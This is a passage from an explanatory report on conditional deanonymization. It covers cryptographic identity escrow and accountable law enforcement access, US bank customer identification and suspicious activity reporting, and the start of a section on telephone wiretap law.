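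The attacker's right to request other openings matters because some encryption is easy to alter. In the toy example, someone who wants the name behind (12, 1) could double the second value and submit (12, 2) as an unrelated case. The opener would decrypt this to 3, and halving 3 modulo 23 gives 13, the identity the opener was supposed to protect. Bellare and colleagues found that they needed encryption that resists this kind of attack and a proof system that prevents an attacker from adapting an old proof to a new ciphertext.

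Full traceability concerns cheating members. The attacker holds the opening key and can take over as many members as it likes. It wins if it produces a valid signature that cannot be opened or that opens to somebody outside its coalition. A scheme with this property is non-frameable in one important sense, since someone who steals the opening key can unmask every member but cannot sign as any of them.

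An opener might also frame someone by lying about the result, so step 6 requires evidence that anyone can check. A dishonest issuer is harder to guard against. Full traceability does not cover an issuer who enrols invented members, so Bellare and colleagues assumed that the attacker does not have the issuer's key. Kohlweiss and Miers (2015), in *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow*, explain why members also need their own key pairs. Otherwise the manager could generate a key, sign something with it and claim that it belonged to a particular user, and a court could not tell this from a real signature. An ordinary company log has the same weakness, because the company that presents it as evidence could also have edited it.

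### Writing the condition into the ciphertext

In the garage example, the opener learns from outside the system when to reveal a name. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's *An Efficient System for Non-transferable Anonymous Credentials with Optional Anonymity Revocation* (2001) makes the condition part of the transaction. A user can show a credential, such as proof of a subscription, as often as she likes without anyone being able to link the uses. For each use, she can agree with the service on a text m that states when someone may identify her. If the service accepts it, she can instead remain unconditionally anonymous.

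The user encrypts a value Y that identifies her. With r as the random number and g, h, y₁, y₂ and y₃ as public values, the ciphertext has four parts:

w₁ = gʳ, w₂ = hʳ, w₃ = y₃ʳ · Y, w₄ = (y₁ · y₂^H(w₁, w₂, w₃, m))ʳ

H is a hash function, which turns its input into a number that changes unpredictably if anything in the input changes. The opener, whom Camenisch and Lysyanskaya call the revocation manager, uses its private key, the other three parts and the text it received to recompute w₄. If the service has replaced "if a court convicts the user of fraud" with "on request", the result does not match and the opener refuses. This check also catches altered ciphertexts like (12, 2).

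The opener can reveal the user's identity to a central authority, or reveal only the pseudonym she uses with the organization that issued her credential. In the second case, a library could tell a university that one of the university's cardholders had broken the rules, and the university could act on its own records without the library learning the cardholder's name.

*Selectively Traceable Anonymity* (von Ahn, Bortz and colleagues, 2006) defines a tracing policy as a list of the groups of voters who may identify a sender by acting together. A policy can require any t of n voters, as in the toy example. The paper also suggests giving a share to each member of a legislature and requiring a majority, which would mean 51 of 100 US senators. Few police forces would accept that requirement for ordinary cases, but it would make secret tracing very hard.

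### What the mathematics leaves to people

A threshold scheme requires a minimum number of key shares, but the people holding them may not all be independent. If one government directs all the holders, as with Clipper's two custodians, they offer little protection against it. He et al. argue that splitting knowledge between agencies, as China's agent system does, at least leaves a paper trail in two offices. Placing holders in different countries would make them harder to compel, but depending on the threshold, it could also let each country's courts block a legitimate opening.

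The opener also has to decide whether the condition has been met. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya's calculation proves that the user agreed to a particular text, but not that a court has convicted anyone of fraud. Their paper lists "whether m is satisfied" as something the manager checks, and their scheme relies on the manager not to identify people otherwise. A machine could check a judge's digital signature on a warrant, but not whether the police had misled the judge.

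As the cryptography improves, people will trust its answer more, so it matters more that each credential was linked to the right person in the first place. If the issuer accepted a forged passport, every later step can work perfectly and still name the wrong person. Von Ahn and colleagues assume for simplicity that the group manager ties each member to a physical identity, which leaves out the hardest part of running the system. Credentials can also change hands. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya tried to discourage this with all-or-nothing sharing, in which a user who lends one credential gives the borrower access to all of them. They also describe a version in which lending a credential exposes a valuable outside secret, such as the key to a bank account. This gives users a good reason not to lend credentials, but it makes a stolen one far more damaging, and the opening will still name the victim.

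People can also bypass the scheme. Suppose an anonymous email network asks every sender to attach a group signature. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that recipients have no reason to discard unsigned messages, so senders have no reason to sign. A trusted inspector could block unsigned mail, but would see everything that passed through. They propose instead that the relays carrying the messages demand a zero-knowledge proof that each hidden message has a signature. They did not consider the general version practical, estimating that each proof would take at least six billion bits (about 750 megabytes), but they found a much more efficient method for two particular networks.

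An anonymous system may also allow tracing that nobody designed. In some networks, a participant can prove that she did not send a given message. If investigators ask everyone for this proof, only the sender cannot give it. Von Ahn and colleagues call such networks coercible, and show that adding group signatures leaves them coercible. Users might therefore trust a careful policy on openings, with several voters and strict rules, while the police could identify senders without using it.

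### Openings that leave a public record

The opener can decrypt a name without telling anyone. Kohlweiss and Miers write that in an ordinary group signature scheme, the manager "can open any message and is simply trusted not to". The evidence in step 6 proves that an announced opening is correct, but it does not reveal secret ones.

Theft of an escrow key is just as hard to notice. Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer point out in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021) that a thief who uses a stolen signing key to sign malware or a fake certificate produces something investigators may find, whereas decrypting with a stolen escrow key leaves no trace. They propose a system in which decryption does not work until the police have published something. The system was designed for messages, but it could be used for encrypted names instead.

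A judge approves a warrant, and the police then activate it by posting to a public ledger whose entries nobody can remove. The post includes a proof that the warrant complies with a published policy, such as a cap on the number of targets, and any information about the warrant that the rules make public. The ledger holds no secret keys, so breaking into it does not give an attacker the means to decrypt anything.

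Green and colleagues distinguish two kinds of access. Prospective access lets the police read only messages sent after the warrant becomes active. The sender's device uses the latest police entry on the ledger to compute an extra ciphertext, which reveals the message if the warrant covers it and otherwise reveals nothing. Retrospective access also lets the police read older messages. It is far harder to make accountable, because the sender has to encrypt before anyone knows whether there will be an investigation. Their construction for retrospective access uses extractable witness encryption, which lets anyone with a particular kind of evidence decrypt a ciphertext. Here, the evidence shows that a valid warrant is on the ledger. They also proved that any system meeting their definition of retrospective access implies an extractable witness encryption scheme for some particular kind of evidence.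 They present this result as a guide to the difficulty, not as proof that every design needs general extractable witness encryption, since some kinds of evidence may allow a trivial version.

Unfortunately, people usually want names retrospectively. The garage owner asks for a name after the murder has happened, and the agents in the ChatGPT case asked about prompts that the user had already typed. A prospective scheme would help identify someone who comes back, but not someone who commits one crime and leaves.

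In Kohlweiss and Miers's scheme, users renew their certificates periodically, perhaps when they pay a phone bill. At each renewal, the authority gives the user an encryption key for escrowing her identity. The authority can decrypt identities escrowed under a suspect's key, but not those escrowed under anyone else's. The user cannot tell which kind of key she has, because the authority disguises keys by raising both of their parts to the same random power. With the numbers from the toy example, squaring both parts of the key (4, 8) gives (16, 18), which still works with the secret 7. When the numbers are large, the new key looks unrelated to the original. The authority later reveals the random powers, so each user can check whether it was able to trace her, which a published total would not tell her. An extension of the scheme also lets the authority trace past actions.

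Other designs leave the police's powers as they are and make their use easier to audit. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) have judges, police and companies publish commitments to their surveillance actions. A commitment fixes what someone wrote without showing it, like a sealed envelope. The parties then prove in zero knowledge that their actions are consistent, and jointly compute statistics without disclosing individual cases. A court could publish reliable totals while an investigation stayed secret.

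A more recent design, *Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance* (2023), by Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues, covers cases where police want to identify a user of a payment system. A judge grants or denies the warrant, an auditor can examine the request afterwards, and the public gets statistics. According to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2023), the technology forces anyone who opens the backdoor to leave a record that they cannot change.

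*Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (Kleppmann, 2021) makes the political case for this approach. Police already get around encryption with methods that provide no accountability, such as exploiting unknown software flaws. Kleppmann argues that an explicit mechanism with safeguards against undetectable mass surveillance would do less harm. This is persuasive only if the police give up the older methods in exchange, and nothing in the cryptography makes them do that. The objection that Abelson and colleagues raised against Clipper's successors, that every added mechanism brings new flaws, also applies. Green and colleagues note that an abuse-resistant system can still be abused, and they aim to let people notice abuse quickly and replace the keys.

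Signature size is no longer a good reason to avoid the basic group signature scheme. In *Short Group Signatures*, Boneh, Boyen and Shacham (2004) reduced a group signature to about the size of an ordinary RSA signature at the same level of security. By 2012 the German federal office for information security had published *Group Signatures*, a study by Manulis, Fleischhacker and colleagues of how the technique could be used for logging in. The accountable versions were further from use. According to MIT News, Frankle and colleagues were exploring a prototype with federal judges in 2018, and KIT reported in 2023 that the German design still faced technical and legal problems.

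## Bank identity checks and suspicion reports

Cryptographers' designs for identity escrow have seen little use, but banks have run a scheme with a similar purpose for decades. A bank has to know who its customers are and monitor their transactions. When its staff find something suspicious, the bank sends the customer's name and transactions to the government. The industry calls these duties "know your customer", or KYC. In the United States they are based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records and report on their customers. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, administers the law and runs the database of reports.

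### Opening an account

Before opening a personal account, an American bank must obtain at least the customer's name, date of birth, address and taxpayer identification number, according to the eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*. For most Americans, the taxpayer number is the Social Security number. A foreigner can give a passport number instead of a taxpayer number.

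The bank must check these facts within a reasonable time, and well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who Ruth is. It can look at an unexpired photo identity document, or compare what she said with a credit bureau's file or a public database, so a bank that opens accounts online may never see a document. The bank must also check her name against government lists of suspected terrorists. If it cannot establish who she is, its procedures must cover when to refuse or close the account and when to report her.

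The bank keeps the four facts until five years after the account closes. For an identity document, the rule requires the bank to keep only a description, such as the type, number and expiry date, not a picture. Banks can also rely on a check made by another regulated institution, if that institution certifies every year, under contract, that it follows the rules. One check can then serve several companies, which is useful to any industry that has to identify its customers. The US government has proposed comparable rules for companies that rent out computing power.

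Ruth also owns a restaurant with her brother through a company. A bank can't learn much about who controls a company from its name, so since 2018 banks have had to identify a company's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owns 25% or more of it and one person who controls it. Ruth has 60% and her brother 40%, so the bank needs the name, address, date of birth and identification number of both. If five people each owned 20%, the bank would have to identify only the person in control. The bank verifies that the named people exist, but it can normally take the company's word that they are the real owners.

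The bank then builds a profile of what it expects from the restaurant and how risky it considers the account. Restaurants take a lot of cash, which criminals can mix with their own, so Ruth's may get a higher rating than a dentist's practice. The rating is weak evidence against any particular customer. *Getting to Effectiveness*, by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, reports on a 2018 survey of 19 of the group's members, which rated about 2.36 million customers as high-risk. At the median bank, about 6% of those customers were the subject of a suspicion report in 2017, and police followed up on 0.3%.

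### From an alert to a report

Banks must also monitor transactions continuously, and large ones use software that raises an alert when an account departs from its expected pattern. Suppose the restaurant normally deposits $6,000 a week, then receives $40,000 from an unfamiliar foreign company and sends most of it elsewhere the next day. An analyst reviews the alert and earlier transactions, and may also open a case or ask Ruth what the money was for. If she has a loan agreement with a cousin who is paying for a new kitchen, and the outgoing payment went to a builder, the analyst can close the case.

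If not, the bank may have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). Under the eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect one of these things:

- The money comes from crime, or someone is trying to disguise money that does.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act's requirements.
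- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is unusual for this customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation.

The last of these does not require the analyst to suspect a particular crime. The bank has 30 days to file after it first detects the facts, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect. If a crime needs immediate attention, the bank must also telephone the police.

The 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 SARs, one for every 25 alerts. Several alerts can feed into one report, so the other 24 were not all false alarms. Still, analysts spend much of their time on customers the bank never reports.

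The rules encourage banks to report in doubtful cases, because a bank that reports an innocent customer is protected from liability, while one that misses a criminal may face a penalty. Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* describes "defensive filing", in which banks report mainly because they fear criticism from government examiners, and quotes an investigator's complaint that agents cannot tell which reports matter. Bank examiners look chiefly for failures to report, whereas oversight of other conditional deanonymization systems mostly exists to prevent identities from being revealed improperly. In each of the fiscal years 2015 to 2018, examiners cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations of the Act, according to *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress.

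### What the customer may know

Nobody at the bank may tell Ruth that it has reported her. The ban covers the SAR and any information that would reveal its existence. If she sues the bank and subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse and inform FinCEN. Government officials are under a similar ban, and their official duties do not include releasing SARs for private lawsuits or in response to public records requests.

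Secrecy keeps suspects from moving their money or destroying evidence, and it protects the bank employees who report them. It also prevents Ruth from correcting a mistake. If an analyst misread the foreign payment, the report stays in the database without her explanation, and any agency that later searches for her name may find it.

Banks have often interpreted the ban broadly and told customers nothing. In September 2026 FinCEN and the banking regulators said in a joint statement that this is unnecessary, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary in *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). A bank can discuss the underlying transactions, ask where money came from and tell a customer that a frozen or closed account may relate to suspected fraud, but it still cannot mention a SAR. The statement did not change the law, so customers who want a reason still depend on the bank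 choosing to give one.

### Searches without a warrant

Ruth's report goes into FinCEN's database, where many agencies can find it. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), 464 federal, state and local agencies had access to the search tool that year and ran about 2.5 million searches. Some federal agencies also have the data in their own systems, where they ran another 61.4 million. With so many searches, more were probably run by computers matching lists of names than by officers typing them in. None of these searches requires a judge's approval. An agency can also ask the bank for the documents behind a SAR, and the bank must hand them over without a subpoena.

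Investigators can also start with a name and ask banks for matching records. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, FinCEN sends financial institutions the names of people whom police reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering, and the institutions search their records. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects to 13,887 institutions and received 64,259 positive responses, an average of about nine per subject. More than 7,200 institutions have also registered to share information with one another under section 314(b).

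The legal basis for this is a 1976 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Miller*. Treasury agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery in Georgia got Mitch Miller's checks, deposit slips and other records from two banks, which did not tell him. The agents used grand jury subpoenas that an appeals court later held defective. The Supreme Court ruled that the defects did not matter because the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, did not protect Miller's interest in the records. They belonged to the banks, and Miller had taken the risk that the banks would pass on what he revealed to them. This reasoning is called the third-party doctrine, and in 1979 the Court applied it to the telephone numbers a person dials.

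Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that a person cannot take part in modern economic life without a bank account, so the disclosure is not really voluntary. His argument is stronger against the current system, because the law makes banks demand some of the information and report it. But the Court had already upheld the Act's record-keeping requirements in 1974. In 1978 Congress passed the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which generally gives customers notice and a chance to object when a federal agency requests their bank records. It exempts reports required by law, so it did not help people in Ruth's position.

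In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court left *Miller* in place but declined to extend the doctrine to long-term records of a phone's location, for which police now generally need a warrant. The government can argue that *Miller* also covers the details a person gives a company when signing up for a chatbot. That argument is harder to make for prompts, which can reveal as much about a person as the location records in *Carpenter*.

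### Structuring

A bank also files a currency transaction report, or CTR, when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one day, even if the bank suspects nothing.

Suppose Ruth's restaurant takes $18,000 in cash during a festival. If she deposits it all on Monday, the bank files a CTR. If she deposits $9,000 at one branch that morning and $9,000 at another in the afternoon, the bank must add the deposits together and still file a CTR. If she deposits half on Monday and half on Tuesday, the bank files none. If she split the money to avoid the report, she has committed a crime called structuring, even if every dollar came from selling food and she paid tax on it. If she split it because she ran out of time on Monday, she has done nothing wrong, but the bank's software receives the same deposit data in both cases.

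Ruth could also end up worse off. A CTR is routine, and she may know about it because the bank asks for her identification. If her deposits appear designed to avoid a CTR, the bank may file a SAR, which is secret and marks her as a suspect. Among the banks in the 2018 survey that recorded the type of alert, 18% of alerts concerned structuring, and police followed up on 3,545 of the resulting SARs. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used to seize money from small businesses because of their deposit patterns alone. After criticism, it announced in 2014 that it would generally stop when the money came from a lawful source, and Congress restricted the practice in 2019.

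The two kinds of trigger therefore support each other. Anyone can evade a published threshold, but a judgment of suspicion catches some of the people who do. It also gives bank analysts discretion over honest customers. Neither trigger is stable. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. According to the GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880, and a threshold that kept pace with prices would have eliminated at least 90% of CTRs every year since 2014. Inflation has extended the reporting rule to far smaller purchases than it originally covered, without a vote to widen it.

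### How police use the reports

In fiscal year 2025 banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs), up from 4.3 million in 2022, and 21.5 million currency transaction reports (CTRs). Their usefulness is much harder to measure. Among banks in the 2018 survey that tracked police inquiries, a median of 4% of SARs and an average of 0.44% of CTRs led to a follow-up. These figures understate use, because an agent can read a report in the database without contacting the bank. The GAO looked at access records instead and found that, from 2014 to 2023, agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the CTRs filed in that period. This measure is more generous, because an agency can open a report that turns out not to be useful.

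Many investigations draw on these reports. The IRS (2026) reported that its criminal investigators searched the data in 94% of cases in fiscal year 2025, and that almost 89% of investigations had at least one report on the main subject. The share of FBI investigations linked to SARs or CTRs ranged from 15% in international terrorism to 48% in the bureau's organized-crime drug program. In a GAO survey of 5,257 staff at six federal agencies, more than 72% had used the reports between 2015 and 2018. These staff found the reports most useful for identifying new subjects and expanding existing investigations.

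Both sets of figures can be right, because there are millions of reports and few investigations. The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) lists 1,710 investigations, of which 11.7%, or about 200, originated from a report of any kind. Of those, 89.3%, or about 180, started from a SAR, compared with 4.8 million SARs filed that year. The IRS is only one of the agencies that use the data, and a report can matter years after the bank files it, but these figures suggest that banks' suspicions rarely start an IRS case. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that opposes the reporting system, notes that the 11.7% figure has fallen for four years in a row, but mistakenly attributes all of it to SARs.

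The IRS also advertises a 98% conviction rate in cases that used reports. Without the rate in similar cases that did not use them, it is hard to tell whether the reports helped, and prosecutors tend to bring cases they expect to win. In 2024 the GAO urged the government to develop a consistent way of tracking the outcomes of its efforts against illicit finance. Without one, neither Congress nor the agencies can judge how well those efforts work.

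### How much criminal money is caught

Three widely cited estimates compare the money that authorities recover with the money that criminals make. In a 2011 report, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) combined earlier studies of criminal income and concluded that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7% of the world economy. It compared this with the seizures countries had reported. Europol, the European Union's police agency, surveyed member states' asset recovery offices about seizures from 2010 to 2014 and divided the results by an existing estimate of income from illegal markets in the EU. In a 2020 article in *Policy Design and Practice*, Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, compared global recoveries with criminal proceeds and with what businesses spend on compliance. He argued that anti-money-laundering rules might be the world's least effective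 policy experiment.

| Estimate | Criminal money per year | Recovered per year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNODC (2011), world | $1.6 trillion laundered | About $3 billion | About 0.2% |
| Europol (2016), EU | €110 billion from illegal markets | €2.4 billion frozen, €1.2 billion confiscated | 2.2% frozen, 1.1% confiscated |
| Pol (2020), world | About $3 trillion in proceeds | About $3 billion | About 0.1% |

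Europol's percentage is ten times as high as UNODC's partly because its estimate of criminal income covers only some illegal markets. Pol's is lower than UNODC's mainly because he counts all criminal proceeds, not only the laundered part. The estimates are not independent, since UNODC's figure for total proceeds, 3.6% of the world economy, comes to about $3 trillion at the economy's 2018 size. All of them divide a rough count of seizures by a guess at sums that criminals try to hide, so the decimal places are not reliable. But even if UNODC had overestimated laundering fivefold, the recovered share would be only about 1%.

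Bank reporting accounts for an even smaller share, because police would recover some of this money without it. But the estimates leave out most of what defenders of the rules value. Their first argument is that the rules deter people. A drug dealer who can't walk into a bank with a bag of cash has to smuggle it, pay a professional launderer or invent a business, all of which cost money and create witnesses. Seizure figures don't measure this effect, and researchers have no good comparison group because nearly every country has adopted similar rules. Deterrence is plausible, but neither side has a convincing estimate of its size.

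The defenders' second argument has better evidence. Police mostly use bank records to trace people after a crime, which is consistent with the finding that 11.7% of IRS investigations began with a report but 89% involved one. A custodian that started keeping names only after the police became interested would be useless to them. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program, which helps victims of online fraud, is an example of how tracing can work. In fiscal year 2025, victims reported losses of $362.6 million to the program, FinCEN's partners froze $182.2 million, and $95.5 million went back to victims. However, the program starts from a victim's complaint, so it supports identifying account holders more than filing millions of suspicion reports.

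### What it costs

Banks produced most of the estimates of compliance costs. The 19 banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey employed more than 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on Bank Secrecy Act compliance. That is $3,750 for each of their 640,000 SARs, although the money also paid for identity checks and cash reports. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and benefits from high estimates, put the annual cost of financial crime compliance in the United States and Canada at $61 billion in a 2023 study. Pol used a worldwide figure of about $300 billion, extrapolated from industry surveys, to argue that compliance costs exceed recoveries a hundredfold.

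The GAO, which has less of a stake in the answer, examined 11 banks. Their direct compliance costs in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. These costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1% at each of the three largest. On average, verifying customers' identities accounted for 29% of the cost and reporting for 28%. The GAO chose the banks for variety, so these figures don't describe the whole industry.

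The time needed to file a SAR is also in dispute. FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours, while a Bank Policy Institute (2024) survey of 15 large banks found 21.41. Much of the gap arises because the banks count time spent reviewing alerts and building a case. Their way of counting is better if they do all of this work only because of the law, but they would probably do some of it anyway, because they lose money to fraud.

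### Banks that report and banks that don't

In September 2020 BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the FinCEN Files, an investigation of more than 2,100 leaked SARs covering over $2 trillion in transactions between 1999 and 2017. The journalists found that large banks kept moving money for customers they had reported as suspicious. According to BuzzFeed News, a bank that reports a transaction can still process it and profit from it with little risk of prosecution. The outlet's sources said that nobody reads most SARs.

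The files are a poor sample of SARs. Many came from requests by congressional committees and investigators already interested in particular people, and banks had filed millions of other reports. There is also good reason not to make a bank close an account at the first suspicion, since closing it would warn the customer, and police sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open. But this reason applies only when someone is following up on the report. If nobody reads it, the bank has met its legal duty and the criminal still has an account.

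The leak was a failure by FinCEN, which holds the reports. Natalie Mayflower Sours Edwards, a senior employee there, passed the leaked reports to a journalist and was sentenced to six months in prison. She said she was acting as a whistleblower. The public learned how banks use SARs only because she broke the secrecy that also protects people whom banks report by mistake.

TD Bank's failure was worse. Prosecutors said that between January 2018 and April 2024 its monitoring did not cover $18.3 trillion in transactions, about 92% of the total by value. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. The head of one, Da Ying Sze, deposited large amounts of cash into accounts in other people's names and gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. The bank filed hundreds of cash reports on those deposits without naming him as the depositor.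 In October 2024 TD became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money, and it agreed to pay about $3 billion in all, including a $1.3 billion civil penalty from FinCEN.

This case can support either side of the argument about deterrence. Criminals seem to have looked for a bank with weak controls, which suggests that stronger controls elsewhere made laundering harder. But one careless bank was enough to launder hundreds of millions of dollars. Bribed staff can also defeat an identity check that worked when the account opened, by letting someone other than the named holder use the account.

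### Companies that hide their owners

Criminals can also hide their identities from a bank by using a shell company, which has no real business. Its registered agent or nominal director may know nothing about the person behind it. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their real owners to a new FinCEN database. According to the GAO, the purpose is to prevent people from using corporate structures to conceal illicit finance. FinCEN began collecting the information in early 2024.

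Business groups objected to the burden of the requirement and sued. In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule exempting US companies, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. Only some foreign companies still have to report, and only about their foreign owners. The US Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* called the rule a victory for small businesses and announced that FinCEN would delete the information it had already collected about Americans. Banks had hoped to use the database for their own checks, as Sanneh (2026) reported in *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*.

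Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they argue that FinCEN effectively rewrote a law that Congress had meant to cover these companies, and that deleting the data would violate federal record-keeping rules. It was unclear whether the deletion had begun. If the states win, the duty to report could return, but companies may have to resubmit any deleted information.

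Deletion benefits the owners of honest companies, since nobody can steal or misuse a deleted record. But it leaves banks as the main institutions that ask who owns an American shell company, and a company that never opens a bank account avoids that check too.

### Closed accounts

The cheapest way for a bank to handle risky customers is often to refuse or drop them. A money-transfer shop or a charity that works in a war zone may bring in a few thousand dollars a year in fees, while one missed report about it could cost the bank far more. Banks call dropping such customers de-risking, and many of the customers call it debanking. In a 2018 report, the GAO estimated that 80% of banks along the border with Mexico had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money-laundering risk.

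Most people whose accounts are closed have done nothing wrong, and they have little chance of finding out why it happened. They may turn to cash or informal money senders, which FinCEN acknowledges can make illicit finance harder to detect in its proposed rule, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). The rule would have banks assess customers individually, which FinCEN hopes will protect banks from pressure to close accounts. The proposal also has a political purpose, since it cites an August 2025 executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking". It may not help a customer whom the bank drops simply because she is unprofitable to investigate.

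### Stolen identity documents

Ruth's bank knows where she lives and has her Social Security number. It has to keep this information after she closes her account, so it could still be stolen then. In May 2025 Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer-support contractors to copy records of 69,461 customers. The data included names, home addresses, the last four digits of Social Security numbers, account balances and images of passports and driving licences. The thieves did not get passwords or the keys to customers' funds.

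The thieves used the records to pose as Coinbase staff and persuade customers to send them cryptocurrency. They then demanded $20 million from the company to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused, offered the same sum as a reward for information about them, and estimated that the incident would cost it between $180 million and $400 million.

Cryptocurrency addresses are pseudonyms, and identity checks at exchanges tie them to people. This makes the exchange's customer file especially valuable to thieves, who can learn from it how much someone owns and where to find them. Splitting the file among several custodians would have helped less here than it does in the cryptographic designs, because support staff need to see customers' records. Limiting what each employee can open, and deleting images of documents once someone has verified them, would have reduced the damage. The bank rule shows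 that a company can keep a description of a document without a picture, although fraud investigators may want the picture.

### Reform up to late 2026

Banks and their critics say the system produces too many reports of too little value, and the Treasury has agreed since 2025. The Treasury's main proposal, published in April 2026, would require banks to direct more resources to higher-risk customers and activities than to lower-risk ones. Once a bank has set up a proper program, regulators could take serious action against the bank only for significant or systemic failures to carry out the program. They would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before a major supervisory action. In July the Federal Reserve proposed matching rules for the banks it supervises.

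This proposal would give banks less reason to file suspicion reports defensively. It could also give a bank like TD more room to neglect its monitoring, although a gap covering 92% of transactions would presumably still count as systemic. FinCEN responds that banks could not rely on "paper programs" that exist only in documents. The overhaul was still a proposal on 23 October 2026, when Haque (2026) reported in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* on the debate over whether it would make supervision smarter or weaker.

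K2 Integrity's *FinCEN AML/CFT Proposed Rule* lists two reforms that the proposal leaves out: revised requirements for suspicious activity reports (SARs) and currency transaction reports (CTRs), and more openness from police about how they use the data. FinCEN agreed with the GAO's recommendation to reduce the number of unused CTRs, for example by raising the threshold, but the GAO still lists the recommendation as open. Doubling both thresholds would have cut CTRs by 65% and SARs by 21% in 2018. Police object that they would lose useful evidence, and IRS data gives them some support. In 46% of IRS investigations in fiscal year 2025, the main subject had a CTR below $20,000.

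Some rules have become stricter. Since 2025 FinCEN has required money-transfer and similar businesses in parts of the southwest border region to report cash transactions as small as $1,000, and in September 2026 it renewed the order until March 2027 for a smaller area. FinCEN's *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a joint proposal with the banking regulators, would extend identity checks to companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. But in November FinCEN dropped a 2020 plan to extend its rule on collecting identifying information to much smaller transfers abroad and to cryptocurrency, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

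Another proposal from November 2026 concerns accounts like the one for Ruth's restaurant. Banks used to have to identify and verify a company's owners every time it opened a new account. FinCEN suspended this requirement in February, and the proposal would make the change permanent. A bank would check the owners when the company opened its first account, and again only if the bank had reason to doubt the information or its own procedures called for another check. FinCEN estimates that 14,554 institutions open about 5.5 million accounts for companies each year, according to *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times* (Gayed, 2026). That figure assumes each institution opens 1.5 such accounts per business day, which FinCEN admits may be too low. FinCEN published no estimate of the savings.

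The same proposal would let a bank that sees a risk collect more information about owners, including their immigration status and right to work. American owners would have to give a Social Security number, and the tax numbers that the IRS issues to people who cannot get one would no longer be enough. FinCEN presents the extra questions as an option for banks and a tool against criminal organizations. A restaurant owner could reasonably see them as an immigration check, and any answer she gave could go to the government with a SAR that she would never see. The public can comment on the proposal until 19 January 2027.

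## Lawful interception in telephone networks

In lawful interception, a telephone company sends an agency a copy of a customer's communications, normally only after an agency with legal authority names that customer as a target. Banks, by contrast, monitor all their customers and report the ones they find suspicious. The main American law on how carriers must provide interception, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), dates from 1994, the year the government adopted Clipper as a standard. Clipper was voluntary and few people bought it, but CALEA required carriers to build interception into their networks, and it is still in force.

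### What a judge has to decide

Suppose detectives believe that someone is selling fentanyl by phone, and they know the number but not who uses it. The U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, which Congress first passed in 1968, requires them to apply to a judge in writing and under oath before they can listen. The judge must find probable cause that someone is committing a crime on a statutory list, that the wiretap will pick up communications about it, and that the suspect uses the phone or someone is using it for the crime.

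The judge must also find what lawyers call necessity, meaning that normal investigative methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. In *Electronic Surveillance Title III Affidavits*, the Justice Department tells prosecutors to discuss these other methods in detail, so that agents don't turn too readily to such an intrusive technique.

A wiretap order must identify the target only "if known", so investigators can tap a number and learn from the calls who is using it. They could also subpoena the carrier for the subscriber's name, but a prepaid phone may not have a real name on file. If a known suspect keeps changing phones, federal prosecutors can ask for a "roving" order, which identifies the person but not a particular phone. A senior Justice Department official must approve the request first.

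An order lasts at most 30 days, and each extension needs a new application and the same findings. Agents must try not to intercept unrelated conversations, and must stop once they have what they were looking for. In an emergency, specially designated officers can start listening without an order if they apply for one within 48 hours. If the judge refuses, the law treats the recordings as illegally obtained.

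Within 90 days after a wiretap ends, the judge must ensure that the people named in the order are notified, unless there is good cause to wait. By contrast, a customer may never learn about a suspicion report. The judge decides whether to notify anyone else whose calls the agents heard during the wiretap. According to the *Wiretap Report 2005*, the average wiretap that year picked up the communications of 107 people.

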